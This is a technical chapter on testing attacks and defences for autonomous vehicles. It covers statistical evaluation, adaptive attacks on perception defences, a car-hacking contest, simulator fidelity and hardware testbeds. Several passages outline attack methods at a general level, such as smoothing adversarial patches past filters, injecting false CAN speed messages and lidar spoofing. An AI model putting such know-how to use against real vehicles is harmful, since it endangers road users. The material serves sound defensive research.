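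The defence blocked 23 attacks and let two others succeed. Success fell from 67 to 20 per cent, but 45 runs leave some doubt about both figures. A Wilson interval expresses this doubt as a range. If p is the measured rate, n the number of runs and z is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval, then:

- Centre = (p + z² / 2n) / (1 + z² / n)
- Half-width = z × √(p(1 − p) / n + z² / 4n²) / (1 + z² / n)

For 30 successes, the interval has a centre of 65.4 per cent and a half-width of 13.3 points, so it runs from 52 to 79 per cent. For 9 successes, it runs from 11 to 34 per cent.

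These intervals treat the two sets of runs as unrelated, although each defended run has an undefended partner in the same scenario. The exact McNemar test uses these pairs, leaving out the 20 scenarios whose outcome stayed the same and counting only the 25 that changed. If the defence made no difference, each change would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The chance of two or fewer heads in 25 tosses is 326 / 2²⁵, or about 0.00001. Doubling it to allow for an equally lopsided result in the other direction gives a p-value of about 0.00002, so chance is a very poor explanation for the improvement.

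The tester still cannot conclude that the attack would succeed on 20 per cent of real drives, because the grid gives rain at sunrise the same weight as a sunny noon, however often each occurs on the road. The grid has nine scenarios for each speed, so the nine remaining successes could all be at 10 mph, with the attack working every time at that speed and never at the others. Adding four more speeds at which the attack fails would cut the overall rate to 9 out of 81, or 11 per cent, without any change to the defence.

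Neighbouring scenarios also tend to have the same outcome, so 45 of them give less information than 45 independent drives. The intervals and the p-value assume independence, so the intervals are too narrow and the p-value is too small. A tester should report the results for each speed separately and repeat every scenario with several seeds.

Real tests of defences are often smaller. *Beyond Crash* (2026) reports a test of an image filter on 14 simulated routes. The filter, which smooths areas with unusually sharp contrasts, added 10.7 milliseconds per frame. The attack succeeded on 13 routes (92.9 per cent) without the filter and on 9 (64.3 per cent) with it. Even if the filter blocked four attacks and let no new ones succeed, the McNemar p-value is 0.125. The filter may well help, but 14 routes are too few to show it.

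### Zero successes and rare false alarms

Suppose an attack fails in all ten runs against a defended car. Its true success rate could still be as high as 26 per cent, because an attack with that rate fails ten times in a row about once in 20 attempts. The general formula for this one-sided 95 per cent bound is:

- Highest plausible rate after n failures and no successes = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

About 300 attacks must all fail before the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the attack's success rate falls to 1 per cent. The same reasoning applies to the zeros in the PASS stop-sign study, which used ten runs per configuration.

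A perfect score for a defence needs the same caution. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) tests an alarm for cars that share sensor data with one another. The alarm detected the attack in all 22 simulated drives, which is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 87 per cent.

False alarms have to be far rarer than successful attacks, because a car processes so many frames. At 20 frames a second, it processes 72,000 an hour. Even a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent per frame means 72 alarms an hour, and if the car brakes at each one, the defence is more dangerous than most attackers.

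The usual remedy is to wait for several suspicious frames in a row, as Sabir and colleagues do. False alarms are not independent, since a shadow that triggers one in one frame is usually still there in the next. Three in a row will therefore occur more often than the once in about 14,000 hours expected if they were independent. The tester has to measure the rate by counting alarms on long drives, because it cannot be calculated from single frames. Waiting for two more frames also delays the alarm by a tenth of a second, in which a car at 20 mph travels 0.9 metres.

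To show with 95 per cent confidence that a defence raises less than one false alarm an hour, a tester needs about three hours of driving with no false alarms. The driving should cover different roads and weather, because three hours on one route mostly repeat the same images.

### Adaptive attacks

An attacker who knows about a defence will design around it. A fixed set of attacks cannot adapt to the defence, and most such sets contain attacks optimised against an undefended model. The defence's score on them is therefore closer to an upper limit on its performance against a determined attacker than to an estimate of that performance.

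The image filter in the 14-route test looks for sharp contrasts. Zheng and colleagues explain that an attacker can get past it by making smoothness one of the patch's design goals. They found that redesigned attacks substantially bypassed many of the defences they tested. SAC was easy to defeat, but PAD resisted the attacks fairly well.

Researchers have often skipped adaptive attacks when testing defences. In their 2022 survey, Shen and colleagues found that only three of eight papers on defences had tried any form of adaptive attack. Three is a generous count, because one of those papers only applied existing attacks to the defence's own model. Sensor fusion, probably the most common defence in real cars, has had little testing either. *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) counts 59 attacks on object detection or localisation, and researchers had tested only four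 of them against a system that combines sensors.

There seems to be no newer count of adaptive tests, and recent practice varies. Wu and colleagues tested their defence's continuous mode against two kinds of adaptive attack. In the first, the attacker optimises a patch against several detector variants at once, without knowing the random numbers the car will use. The percentages are the share of images in which the attack worked.

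| What the attacker knows | Variants used to design the patch | Success, no defence | Success, defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ordinary detector | None | 72.8% | 19.5% |
| Also the program that generates the variants | 2 | 62.1% | 25.7% |
| Also the program that generates the variants | 10 | 22.2% | 15.3% |
| Everything except the random numbers | 2 | 62.8% | 24.5% |
| Everything except the random numbers | 10 | 23.4% | 16.9% |

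Wu and colleagues conclude that the defence remains robust, since the best adaptive patch raised the attack's success rate only from 19.5 to 25.7 per cent. But the patches designed with ten variants did worse than the ordinary patch, even with no defence in place. Extra knowledge cannot hurt attackers, because they can ignore it and print the ordinary patch. The ten-variant patches therefore did worse because the optimisation failed, which Wu and colleagues partly acknowledge when they explain that more variants make the problem harder. An attacker with more time and a better method might do considerably better, so 25.7 per cent is a minimum for what adaptive attacks can achieve.

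The second adaptive attack also tried to make the variants agree, because the defence treats disagreement as possible evidence of an attack. It did no better than the first. Neither attack targeted the on-demand mode, whose weak point is probably its trigger. The extra detectors start only after the car has tracked a sign and lost it, so they would not help with a sign the car never detected.

Testers can check an adaptive attack before they treat its failure as evidence that the defence works. The attack should succeed when the defence is off, and it should do at least as well as the ordinary attack when the defence is on. More computing time should not make it weaker.

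Benaharon and colleagues let the attacks and the defence adapt to each other during the test. Besides the robot, they used Autoware in CARLA, where the car had to drive 60 metres along an empty road. Over eight rounds, one coding agent improved the defence and five others improved attacks on the car's internal messages. Each side could read the programs its opponents had used in the previous round.

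In the second round, all five drives timed out. The defender then added a recovery program that bypassed the corrupted messages and controlled the car directly, and in the third round the car reached its goal all five times. A test with fixed attacks might have ended there. In the fourth round, one attacker exploited a rule that kept the recovery program from acting whenever another program was issuing commands, and the car crashed.

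Over the 40 drives, the car reached its goal 18 times, timed out 16 times and crashed 6 times. These totals don't measure how good the defences were, because the group drove the car only once without an attack and never ran the attacks without a defence. Some of the 18 completed drives may have faced weak attacks. The experiment does show that adaptive testing no longer needs a team of specialists working for months, since each agent had 40 minutes per round.

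### The AD2 study

Sahu and colleagues studied attacks on end-to-end driving agents and a detector for those attacks, called AD2. They first ran the agents Transfuser and InterFuser along one 1,130-metre route through dense traffic in CARLA. The first attack blurred the camera images, as sound waves can do by disturbing an image stabiliser. The second added faint patterns that object detectors mistake for objects, and the third imitated the coloured stripes that electromagnetic interference can cause.

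Blurring did the most consistent damage. The table gives the driving score, which is the percentage of the route completed, reduced for each collision or traffic violation.

| Agent | No attack | Every frame blurred | Every 4th frame | Every 11th frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfuser | 100 | 0.1 | 18 | 36 |
| InterFuser | 74 | 1.5 | 26 | 70 |

The results for the stripes are harder to interpret. InterFuser scored 100 in three of the nine striped settings, which is better than its score without any attack, when it drove so cautiously that it ran out of time. The study reports one result per setting and no variation between runs, so differences of this size may be due to chance. The collapse under constant blurring is too large and too consistent across the two agents to be due to chance.

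The detector is a small neural network that compares the three cameras' pictures with one another and with the previous set, then labels the current set as normal or as one of the three attacks. Sahu and colleagues trained it on 11,210 examples from one route and tested it on 4,450 from another. It labelled every test example correctly, including 1,780 normal ones, and took 0.16 milliseconds per example on a workstation graphics card.

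The runner-up, CyberDet, labelled 98.1 per cent of the examples correctly but mistook 2.5 per cent of the normal ones for attacks. At 20 frames a second, that is about 1,800 false alarms an hour. AD2 is clearly better. It raised no false alarms in 1,780 examples, though its true rate could still be as high as 0.17 per cent, or about 120 an hour. The uncertainty is larger than this because the test examples were taken one second apart on a single route.

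Sahu and colleagues also tested AD2 only on the types of attack it had been trained on. They tried another method, which learns what normal images look like and flags anything unusual. It detected the blurring but could not distinguish the other two attacks from normal driving. This suggests that AD2's perfect score depends on having seen examples of each attack.

The group also did not try adaptive attacks. They argue that an attacker would need very precise sound or electromagnetic signals to fool both the detector and the agent. This argument is reasonable for the blurring and the stripes, which depend on physical interference with the hardware, but less convincing for the second attack, in which the attacker already controls individual pixels.

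Finally, the detector was never used during a drive. The study covers only the two conditions without a defence and leaves the two with a defence to future work, in which an alarm might hand control to a backup program that parks the car. Until someone runs those conditions, it remains unclear whether the car could stop in time or how often a false alarm would make it park.

### How a contest can score defenders

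The Car Hacking: Attack & Defense Challenge, held in South Korea in late 2020, scored both attackers and defenders, whereas contests usually reward only attackers. In *Car Hacking and Defense Competition on In-Vehicle Network* (2021), Kang, Kwak and colleagues describe how they organised it. The target was the internal network of a new Hyundai Avante, which carries messages between parts such as the steering, dashboard and driver-assistance systems. The messages do not identify their senders, so an attacker with access to the network can inject false ones.

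Nineteen teams submitted results in the preliminary round, in which they labelled recorded messages as normal or malicious. Seven reached the final, where each had ten minutes to carry out up to five attacks on the car, which stood still on a lift. An attack counted only if the staff could see its effect. After each session, the organisers sent the recorded traffic to every team's detection program. The programs ran on identical cloud computers that the teams could no longer access and had 20 minutes to label all the messages.

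To score the answers, the organisers needed to know which messages were false. They altered the attack programs to send a copy of each false message to a separate network. Any message in the car's traffic that matched a copy was automatically labelled "attack", so the labels did not rely on the attackers' own account of what they had sent.

Detection made up 50 per cent of the final score, attacks 30 per cent and a presentation 20 per cent. The detection score used the F1 measure:

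- Precision = attack messages correctly flagged / all messages flagged
- Recall = attack messages correctly flagged / all attack messages
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Attackers earned points for severity, variety and stealth. The stealth score was one minus the average F1 of all the teams' detectors, so an attack that no detector caught scored 1.

| Team | Average F1 | Average detection time | Attack score | Detection method |
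|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.869 | 33 s | 71.0 | Rules |
| B | 0.864 | 155 s | 57.2 | Decision trees and rules |
| C | 0.816 | 355 s | 79.6 | Decision trees and lists |
| D | 0.812 | 257 s | 66.7 | Decision trees |
| E | 0.675 | 295 s | 63.4 | Rules and decision trees |
| F | 0.445 | 147 s | 38.8 | Decision trees |
| G | 0 | 114 s | 51.7 | Clustering |

Team A's detector was the most accurate and the fastest, and it used no machine learning. The team had worked out the normal timing and content of each type of message, and the detector flagged anything that deviated. Team C had the best attack score, partly because it needed only 2,000 messages, while the other teams sent between 6,000 and 160,000.

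The best detection score was 0.13 lower in the final than in the preliminary round. Kang and colleagues suggest this was because the teams had not seen one another's attacks and because the attackers kept changing the car's settings, which made the normal traffic more varied. If the final had reused the preliminary attacks, it would have overrated every defender.

The scoring has some weaknesses that a benchmark should avoid. An attacker's stealth score depends on which other teams enter, because a detector that catches nothing, like Team G's, makes every attack look stealthier. Teams also ran their detectors on their own attacks, which they knew in advance. And a detector can have a good F1 score and still raise many false alarms. With a precision and recall of 0.87, it would flag about 260 normal messages in a ten-minute session with 2,000 attack messages.

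The contest did not test whether a warning would come in time, because the programs received the traffic only after each session. It also could not test driving conditions, because the car was on a lift. Kang and colleagues suggest using a test track, a rolling road or a simulator in future editions.

In a simulator, organisers could run all four conditions for every pair of teams. With seven teams and five attacks each, one scenario would need 245 runs with an attack and a defence, 35 with an attack alone, seven with a defence alone and one with neither. At a minute per run, one computer could finish all 288 in less than five hours.

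## Checking whether the simulation is close enough to the physical world

A simulator could run the 288 drives of such a contest in an afternoon, but the scores would be a poor guide to physical cars if the simulated camera, brakes or attacker behaved differently from real ones. Builders therefore have to compare the simulator with physical measurements and decide which differences matter for their question.

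### Fidelity and realism

Fidelity is how closely a simulator reproduces the measured behaviour of the physical thing it represents. It differs from realism, which is how closely the whole test, including the driving stack, attacker and setting, resembles deployment, and a test can have one without the other.

*Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks* (Mohan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks on a full-size Audi Q8 at three junctions. The car's sensors and Autoware's perception software supplied live data, which a program condensed into 97 numbers describing the car, its lane and the ten nearest road users. Three neural networks predicted the car's path from these numbers, and all three were accurate without an attack. An attack that changed each number by at most 0.05 moved the end of the predicted path by up to about 8 metres.

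The test used a real car, real sensors and a real road, so simulator fidelity is not a concern. But the attacker needed access to the car's internal data, and the same limit of 0.05 applied to distances, speeds and angles. The test was also open-loop, meaning the car never followed the predicted paths.

Conversely, a simulator could render the street perfectly and still produce wrong results for the commercial cars that Wang, Xie and colleagues tested, if its driving stack lacked those cars' apparent memory for signs.

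Fidelity is easier to check one part at a time:

- **Image rendering:** The simulated camera should record a printed pattern with the colours, glare and blur of a real one. CARLA's daytime lighting, which bleached the patches of Wong and colleagues, may fail this test.
- **Sensor models:** Simulated GPS and lidar need realistic noise and gaps. In *Drift with Devil*, noise-free data made sensor fusion look much safer than recorded data did.
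- **Vehicle motion:** The simulated car should brake and steer like the physical one.
- **Timing:** Pictures and commands should arrive as often, and as late, as they do in the car.
- **The attacker's modelled abilities:** If a plug-in writes false values into the sensor data, a physical attacker should be able to produce the same values.

How much each part of the simulation matters depends on the attack. Poor image rendering does not affect a GPS attack on a car without cameras, but it can determine the result of a test with a printed patch.

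### Why the PASS developers chose simulation

Shen and colleagues compared simulation with real vehicles on six points before they designed PASS.

| Point | Better choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | Real vehicle | The car, sensors and surroundings are all physical |
| Cost | Simulation | Nobody has to buy a research car or rent a track |
| Safety | Simulation | A successful attack injures nobody |
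| Flexibility | Simulation | Researchers can change the road, the weather and the attack in software |
| Speed | Simulation | Each test takes less time to prepare and repeat |
| Reproducibility | Simulation | Other groups can run the same scenario |

They therefore built PASS around a simulator, and give three reasons for accepting the lower fidelity. Their comparison with physical drives gave good results, simulators are improving, and a practical attack should work in more than one environment, so a simulator can count as one of them.

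The third reason is the weakest. If a patch works on every real street but fails in the simulator because of the simulated lighting, the benchmark will underrate a dangerous attack. The argument therefore has to depend mostly on the first reason.

### The PASS fidelity test

Shen and colleagues made two comparisons, both with the ShapeShifter stop-sign attack. In the first, they checked that they had reproduced the attack by comparing their simulated results with the physical results from the original ShapeShifter paper at 15 combinations of distance and angle. The results agreed at 14 of the 15 positions, all except 25 feet straight ahead. Two unrelated sets with the same numbers of successes would agree at about ten positions on average, so this is reasonable evidence that the simulation is close to the physical world. However, the positions were few and the camera stood still. A mismatch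 could also have come from the reproduced attack instead of the simulator.

For the second comparison, Shen and colleagues put the printed pattern on a portable stop sign on a closed, dead-end road. They drove towards it 20 times at 10 mph from 300 feet away, filming with an iPhone on the windscreen, and ran the detector on the video. They compared the detector's confidence in the sign, sampled 20 times a second, with its confidence during one simulated drive on a similar road. The correlation between the simulated drive and each physical drive ranged from 0.62 to 0.80, with a mean of 0.75. They conclude that the simulator is faithful enough for this kind of security test.

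They used Pearson's correlation coefficient. If x stands for the physical confidences and y for the simulated ones, then:

- r = Σ(x − mean x)(y − mean y) / √(Σ(x − mean x)² × Σ(y − mean y)²)

The formula subtracts each drive's mean and divides by its spread. It therefore measures whether the two confidences rise and fall together, and ignores whether they have similar values. In this invented example, the correlation is a perfect 1:

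| Distance to the sign | Physical confidence | Simulated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 40 m | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| 30 m | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| 20 m | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| 10 m | 0.45 | 0.85 |

The detector in the ShapeShifter test reports a sign when its confidence reaches 0.3. At that threshold, the simulated car would detect the sign at 50 metres, while the physical car would not detect it until it was between 30 and 20 metres away. A car travelling at 25 mph needs 18 metres to brake, so the physical car would have very little time to start braking.

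A shared trend can also produce a high correlation. Detectors usually become more confident as a sign gets closer, because it fills more of the picture. Both drives began with a distant sign, so confidence would probably have risen in both at first, even if the simulator had drawn the pattern badly.

The pattern may have reversed this trend near the sign. In the PASS stop-sign runs at 10 mph, the detector missed the sign in 91 per cent of frames within 10 metres and 67 per cent of frames within 30 metres. If confidence fell at the same distance in the physical drives, part of the correlation reflects the pattern's own effect. But the group compared only drives past the altered sign, so it is impossible to tell how large that part is.

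All 20 correlations were statistically significant, but this adds little evidence that the simulation is close to the physical world. A 300-foot drive at 10 mph lasts about 20 seconds and gives roughly 400 values. With 400 independent values, even a correlation of 0.1 would be significant. These values are far from independent because consecutive frames look much alike, so the significance test is even harder to interpret.

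The test shows that detection confidence in simulation roughly followed that in the physical world for one attack, one detector and one speed. It does not show whether the detector missed the same number of frames in both settings. It also did not compare how the simulated and physical cars drove, although PASS's main results concern whether a car stops.

### Stronger checks

The first improvement is to add drives past an ordinary sign and a sign with a random pattern. The numbers in this example are invented:

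| | Frames with a detection, physical | Frames with a detection, simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sign | 95% | 70% |
| Attack pattern | 40% | 40% |
| Reduction caused by the pattern | 55 points | 30 points |

Testing an ordinary sign as well as the attack pattern shows that the simulator makes all signs hard to detect and understates the attack's effect by almost half. With the attack pattern alone, the simulated and physical results would match perfectly.

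The second is to measure the absolute error as well as the correlation:

- Mean absolute error = Σ|x − y| / number of values

The error of 0.40 in the earlier table shows that something is wrong. Testers should calculate the error separately for each distance band, because an error at 80 metres rarely matters but one at the braking point can decide the result. They should also compare the longest run of misses, since the tracker discards a sign only after many misses in a row.

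A correlation of 0.75 is also hard to judge without knowing how well two physical drives agree with each other. The group already had the data to check this, because its 20 drives form 190 pairs. If those pairs had an average correlation of 0.77, the simulated drive would be almost as good a match as another physical one. If they averaged 0.95, the simulator would be missing something that the physical drives had in common.

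Finally, testers should compare how the real and simulated cars respond to a stop sign. The real car can safely miss the sign on a closed road with a painted stop line, no junction and a safety driver ready to brake. Testers would record where each car starts braking, where it stops and whether it crosses the line.

Physical runs are expensive, so it makes sense to do them under the conditions where the simulated result changes. In PASS, the ShapeShifter attack made two versions of the driving pipeline run the stop sign at 10 mph but not at 15 mph. Physical runs at those two speeds would be a stricter test of the simulator than runs at 30 mph, where the attack failed by a wide margin. Ten runs at each speed would be enough to detect a large disagreement between the simulated and physical results, but not to distinguish an 80 per cent success rate from 100 per cent.

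Before the first run, the team should write down how much simulation error it will accept. Otherwise, it may be tempted to accept whatever error it finds.

### "Rush Hour": an attack that depended on the time step

A small simulated car can show how much one setting matters. In "Rush Hour", a challenge in the hacking contest UMDCTF 2026, a fixed neural network drives a car towards its destination. The network receives eight numbers, including the car's speed, steering angle and the direction of the destination. Players may disturb these numbers slightly at every time step. They win if the car comes within two metres of a different target in less than 60 seconds. The network receives no information about this target.

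Players received a copy of the simulator that moved the car forward in steps of 0.1 seconds, while the organisers' server used steps of about 0.02 seconds. *UMDCTF 2026*, a player's account of the challenge, gives these results:

| Time step | Disturbance tuned at 0.1 s | Four disturbances tuned at 0.02 s |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | Reached the target | Not reported |
| 0.05 s | Reached the target | Not reported |
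| 0.02 s | Ran out of time | All reached the target |

The first disturbance therefore worked in the player's copy but failed on the server, even though both used the same car, network and target. One of the four retuned versions later succeeded on the server.

The step length affects both how accurately such a simulation calculates the car's movement and how often the network steers. Suppose a car drives at 10 metres per second around a circle with a radius of 20 metres, and a simple program keeps its direction fixed during each step. After two seconds, the calculated position is wrong by 48 centimetres with steps of 0.1 seconds, 24 centimetres with steps of 0.05 seconds and 10 centimetres with steps of 0.02 seconds. The network steers ten times a second with steps of 0.1 seconds and fifty times a second with steps of 0.02 seconds, with a new disturbance each time. The results do not show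 which effect was responsible.

Engineers often check a simulation by halving the time step and seeing whether the result changes. Here, that check would have given false reassurance, because the attack worked at both 0.1 and 0.05 seconds and failed only at a shorter step.

The retuned attacks succeeded at 0.02 seconds, but they may depend on that short step just as the first attack depended on the long one. The account gives no results for them at 0.05 or 0.1 seconds, so it doesn't prove that they are more robust. The shorter step was correct for the contest only because the server used it, and there is no physical car to check either setting against.

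A driving benchmark can easily have the same problem. PASS ran detection and planning every 0.05 seconds, while a recent study discussed below ran CARLA in steps of 0.15 seconds. An attack that succeeds in only one of these settings may be exploiting the simulator. Builders should test each attack at several step lengths, including at least one much shorter than the default. They should also vary the physics step while keeping the command rate (the number of commands per second) constant, to separate the effects of the two. If an attack is meant for a physical car, the simulator's command rate should match the car's.

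### How much the same test varies

Random variation between runs adds to the effect of such settings. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* distinguishes precision (repeated runs vary little) from accuracy (their average is close to a reference such as the physical world). A simulator can be very precise but inaccurate, for example if it makes the car brake too hard by the same amount in every run.

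Rare deviations are easy to overlook. In one early trial described in the same paper, 997 of 1,000 runs were practically identical, but in the other three the path deviated by more than about 10 centimetres. Someone who repeats this test ten times has a 97 per cent chance of not seeing such a deviation.

Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, measured how often this variation changes whether a test passes. They used five combinations of driving software and simulator (CARLA or BeamNG). Depending on the combination and the safety rule, between 1 and 74 per cent of tests passed in some runs and failed in others. In one CARLA scenario, the car avoided a cyclist in the first run and hit the cyclist in the second. Results varied least for the combination that tested only lane keeping.

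They also compared a search program that ran each test once with one that ran it several times and kept the worst result. The program that repeated tests found between 12 and 888 more failures. An attacker who can repeat a run and submit only the best result gains a similar advantage. If a car crashes in 10 per cent of runs for reasons unrelated to the attack, a useless attack has a 65 per cent chance of appearing to succeed at least once in ten runs. A benchmark should therefore count all runs.

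*Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, a more recent study by Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin, repeated 220 short routes in CARLA ten times each. On 96 routes (43.6 per cent), the violation count for at least one rule changed between runs. In MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, this happened in only 3 of 1,000 scenarios.

A route counts as varying even if the car fails every time, for example by hitting one vehicle in some runs and two in others. The share of routes that switched between pass and fail may therefore be lower than 43.6 per cent. The comparison with MetaDrive is loose, because the group used different driving software and scenarios there.

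In their data, repeated runs on 217 of the 220 routes already differed in the first three sets of sensor readings, which suggests that the variation mostly begins when CARLA sets up the scene. It mainly affected collisions with other vehicles and driving too slowly for the traffic, while the number of stop-sign violations never changed. A stop-sign benchmark on an empty road may therefore give repeatable results, but the number may have stayed the same only because the unattacked car always obeyed the signs. An attack that barely works could give less stable results.

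Osikowicz and colleagues recommend running at least 30 scenarios ten times each before the main experiment, which takes 25 hours at five minutes per run. For a benchmark, some of these scenarios should include attacks, because attacks push the car towards the point where small differences change the outcome.

### When physical tests overturn the modelled attacker

In a lidar-spoofing attack, a laser makes the sensor record false points or lose real ones. A simulation usually replaces the laser with a rule about which points the attacker can add or remove. If that rule is wrong, good rendering and an accurate braking model will not correct the error.

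*Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) reports experiments on one sensor model, the Velodyne VLP-16, in which the attack could reliably add at most 200 points. The study then assumed an attacker who can add up to 200 points and choose their positions. Basing the limit on a measurement was sensible, but the measurement came from only one laser set-up and one sensor.

Both soon changed. *Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey of physical attacks on lidar, describes a later set-up that could add thousands of points. It also summarises a study of newer lidars, presented at the security conference NDSS in 2024. These sensors vary the timing of their laser pulses and can mark the pulses to recognise their own. Both features make it difficult to add points in a chosen pattern. The study also found an attack that removes real objects from the newer sensors' data without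 following the pulse timing.

The 200-point rule thus underestimated some attacks on older sensors and overestimated attacks on many newer ones. A defence might do well in a benchmark based on this rule because it detects fake cars, yet offer no protection when an attack removes a real car from the data.

In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) demonstrated laser attacks on a car driving at 60 km/h, using equipment that tracks a moving sensor. Earlier demonstrations had used vehicles moving at no more than about 5 km/h, which gave reason to doubt that an attacker could keep a laser on a car in normal traffic. They also developed a removal attack that works on some recent sensors with marked pulses, if the attacker partly knows how the sensor scans.

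The evidence about driving behaviour is more limited. Sato and colleagues tested a complete driving stack, Autoware, on a small research vehicle at night on a private road. They kept the speed to 5 km/h to avoid damaging the site, so the results at 60 km/h do not show how a complete stack would behave at that speed.

A builder can prepare for such changes by making the attacker's abilities a setting. The benchmark could include one level with 200 added points, one with several thousand and one in which objects disappear. For each level, the builder would list the sensor model, speed and distance at which someone has demonstrated the ability. When a new physical test appears, the builder can add a level or mark an old one as outdated, and the earlier scores remain usable.

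### Official criteria for simulation

Regulators face a similar question when a manufacturer offers simulated drives as evidence that an automated vehicle is safe. The United Nations guidelines of 2023 for validating automated driving systems name five properties by which to judge a simulation:

- **Capability:** what the simulation can represent, and the risks of relying on it
- **Accuracy:** how well it reproduces the data it is meant to match
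- **Correctness:** how sound its data and algorithms are
- **Usability:** what training its users need, and how well the organisation manages its use
- **Fitness for purpose:** how suitable it is for the particular safety assessment

These criteria help show what the PASS test leaves out. The correlation of 0.75 is evidence of accuracy for one measurement. The changing verdicts in CARLA raise a question about correctness, and a sound simulator can still fail on usability if a new user forgets to fix the time step. Fitness for purpose is perhaps the most useful of the five criteria, because it requires builders to say what a simulator has been validated for.

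The guidelines deal with safety assessment, so a security benchmark has to add its own check of the attacker's modelled abilities.

### When a cheap simulator is enough

A simple simulator that skips camera images and detailed physics can run far more scenarios on the same computer. Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026), in *SimFusion*, measured how much this reduces reliability. They ran 592 scenarios in both a simple and a detailed simulator. The simple runs gave the driving software the true positions of objects and were between 1.8 and 4 times as fast as the detailed ones.

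The detailed and less detailed simulators agreed on 78.5 per cent of scenarios for Autoware Mini, a driving stack, and on 62.3 per cent for FrenetiX, a motion planner. Nearly all of this agreement was on safe drives, and both kinds of simulator reported a failure in only 1.7 per cent of scenarios. Sorokin and colleagues write that the less detailed simulators mostly erred by missing failures, but percentages in a footnote imply that false alarms were more common. Either way, the less detailed simulators reproduced at most about a quarter of the failures seen in the detailed ones.

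The group then trained a program to predict where the two simulators would agree, and sent only the remaining scenarios to the detailed one. In the same time, this found 2.1 times as many confirmed failures as using the detailed simulator alone, with 31 per cent fewer detailed runs. The less detailed simulator was clearly useful for searching, but less reliable for declaring a scenario safe. When the group took a sample of scenarios that had passed after being run only in the less detailed simulator and reran them in the detailed one, 20 per cent of the emergency-braking scenarios and 16 per cent of the FrenetiX scenarios failed.

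*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes a related approach in which testers trust a result more when two simulators agree on it. This works well for finding results that depend on one simulator's quirks. But two simulators can share an error, such as the same overly generous model of a laser attack, so their agreement cannot replace a physical measurement.

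The table applies these findings to the kinds of question a builder is likely to ask.

| Question | What has to match the physical world | Is a cheap simulator enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Can a malformed message exploit a planted parser bug? | The software and the message format | Yes, and the parser can even run without a simulated road |
| Which of two false GPS signals misleads a filter more? | Sensor noise and the timing of readings | Yes, if it uses recorded sensor noise |
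| Can other vehicles provoke a planning error? | Vehicle motion and the behaviour of traffic | For the search; repeat failures and a sample of safe runs in a detailed simulator |
| Does a printed pattern hide a sign from the detector? | Image rendering, including print colours, light and the camera | No; use detailed rendering and film the printed sign |
| Does the pattern make the car run the sign? | Rendering, timing and braking | No; add physical runs near the speed at which the result changes |
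| Does a defence react in time? | Processing time on the car's own computer, and braking | Only with the measured delay included |
| Can an attacker produce these false lidar points? | The laser, the sensor and the movement between them | No; only a test on the physical sensor can answer this |
| Is a particular commercial car vulnerable? | The car's own software, sensors and safety functions | No; test that car |

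## Adding model cars, vehicle hardware and full-size cars

Many questions that a builder cannot answer with a cheap simulator need some physical equipment, but few need a whole car. The builder can make one part of the test physical and leave the rest in the simulator. The table lists the main options, roughly from cheapest to most expensive.

| Option | What becomes physical | What stays simulated or missing |
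|---|---|---|
| Vehicle electronics connected to a simulator | Control units and their network, or the driving computer | The road, the sensors and the car's motion |
| Model car | Sensors, computer and motion | Road speed, and the weight and brakes of a full-size car |
| Stationary car facing a screen | The car's own camera and driving software | The road, the traffic and the car's motion |
| Full-size car on a closed site | The whole car | Often the other traffic |

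Boards of the first kind can cost as little as $210, while a fully equipped research car costs about $250,000.

### Vehicle electronics connected to a simulator

A car's internal network, most commonly a Controller Area Network (CAN), connects small computers called electronic control units. Toyota's RAMN is a credit-card-sized board with four of these units connected by CAN. RAMN's *General Information* explains that the board can run in a closed loop with CARLA, so that values such as the simulated car's speed travel over a real network. This is useful for testing false network messages but not a printed patch, because the camera is still simulated.

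A full RAMN set costs about $210 if the buyer orders five, according to RAMN's *PCB Ordering*. Toyota's earlier test kit, PASTA, went on sale for $28,300, according to Dark Reading's *Toyota's Car-Hacking Tool Now Available*. RAMN sends the same messages as PASTA by default, but its microcontrollers are not automotive grade and users cannot connect its network to a real car.

Antmicro's *Toyota RAMN and CARLA in Renode* (2026) describes a software copy of the RAMN board that connects to CARLA. Other groups can use the copy to repeat a test without buying anything, but it lacks the physical electronics that were the reason for using RAMN.

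When testing a slow defence, the driving computer is the more important part to replace with real hardware. In *FaultGene* (2026), CARLA runs on a workstation and sends six or three camera streams, depending on resolution, to a small Nvidia computer of a kind used in robots. This computer processes ten pictures a second from each stream and returns 100 driving commands a second. If a defence runs too slowly on it, the simulated car receives its commands late, as a real car would.

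### HackCar

*HackCar* (Stabili, Valgimigli and colleagues, 2024) describes a model car with an onboard CAN network. The team added a lidar with a range of 10 metres to a 1:10 Traxxas model of a Ford Fiesta rally car. A small computer looks for obstacles in the lidar data and sends target values for motor speed, steering and braking over the network every 10 milliseconds. A second controller, of a type common in production cars, applies these values. The car can follow a set route or respond to a remote control, and it brakes automatically for obstacles in both modes.

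Two more controllers are reserved for attacks and defences. In the attack test, the first sent a false speed message after each real one. Without the attack, the car detected an obstacle about half a metre ahead and stopped in under a second. In the other run, the attack began five seconds before the car detected the obstacle. The motor kept running at about 6,000 revolutions a minute, and the car hit the obstacle. The published graphs show one run of each kind, so they show that the attack can work but not how often.

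Stabili and colleagues did not test a defence. They argue that running an existing detection program on the spare controller would add little to the research. It would still be a worthwhile next experiment. The attack roughly doubles the number of speed messages, and about 500 false ones arrive before the car detects the obstacle, so a program that counts speed messages should detect the attack. Responding to the attack is harder, because a car that ignores all speed messages after an alarm will also ignore the message to stop.

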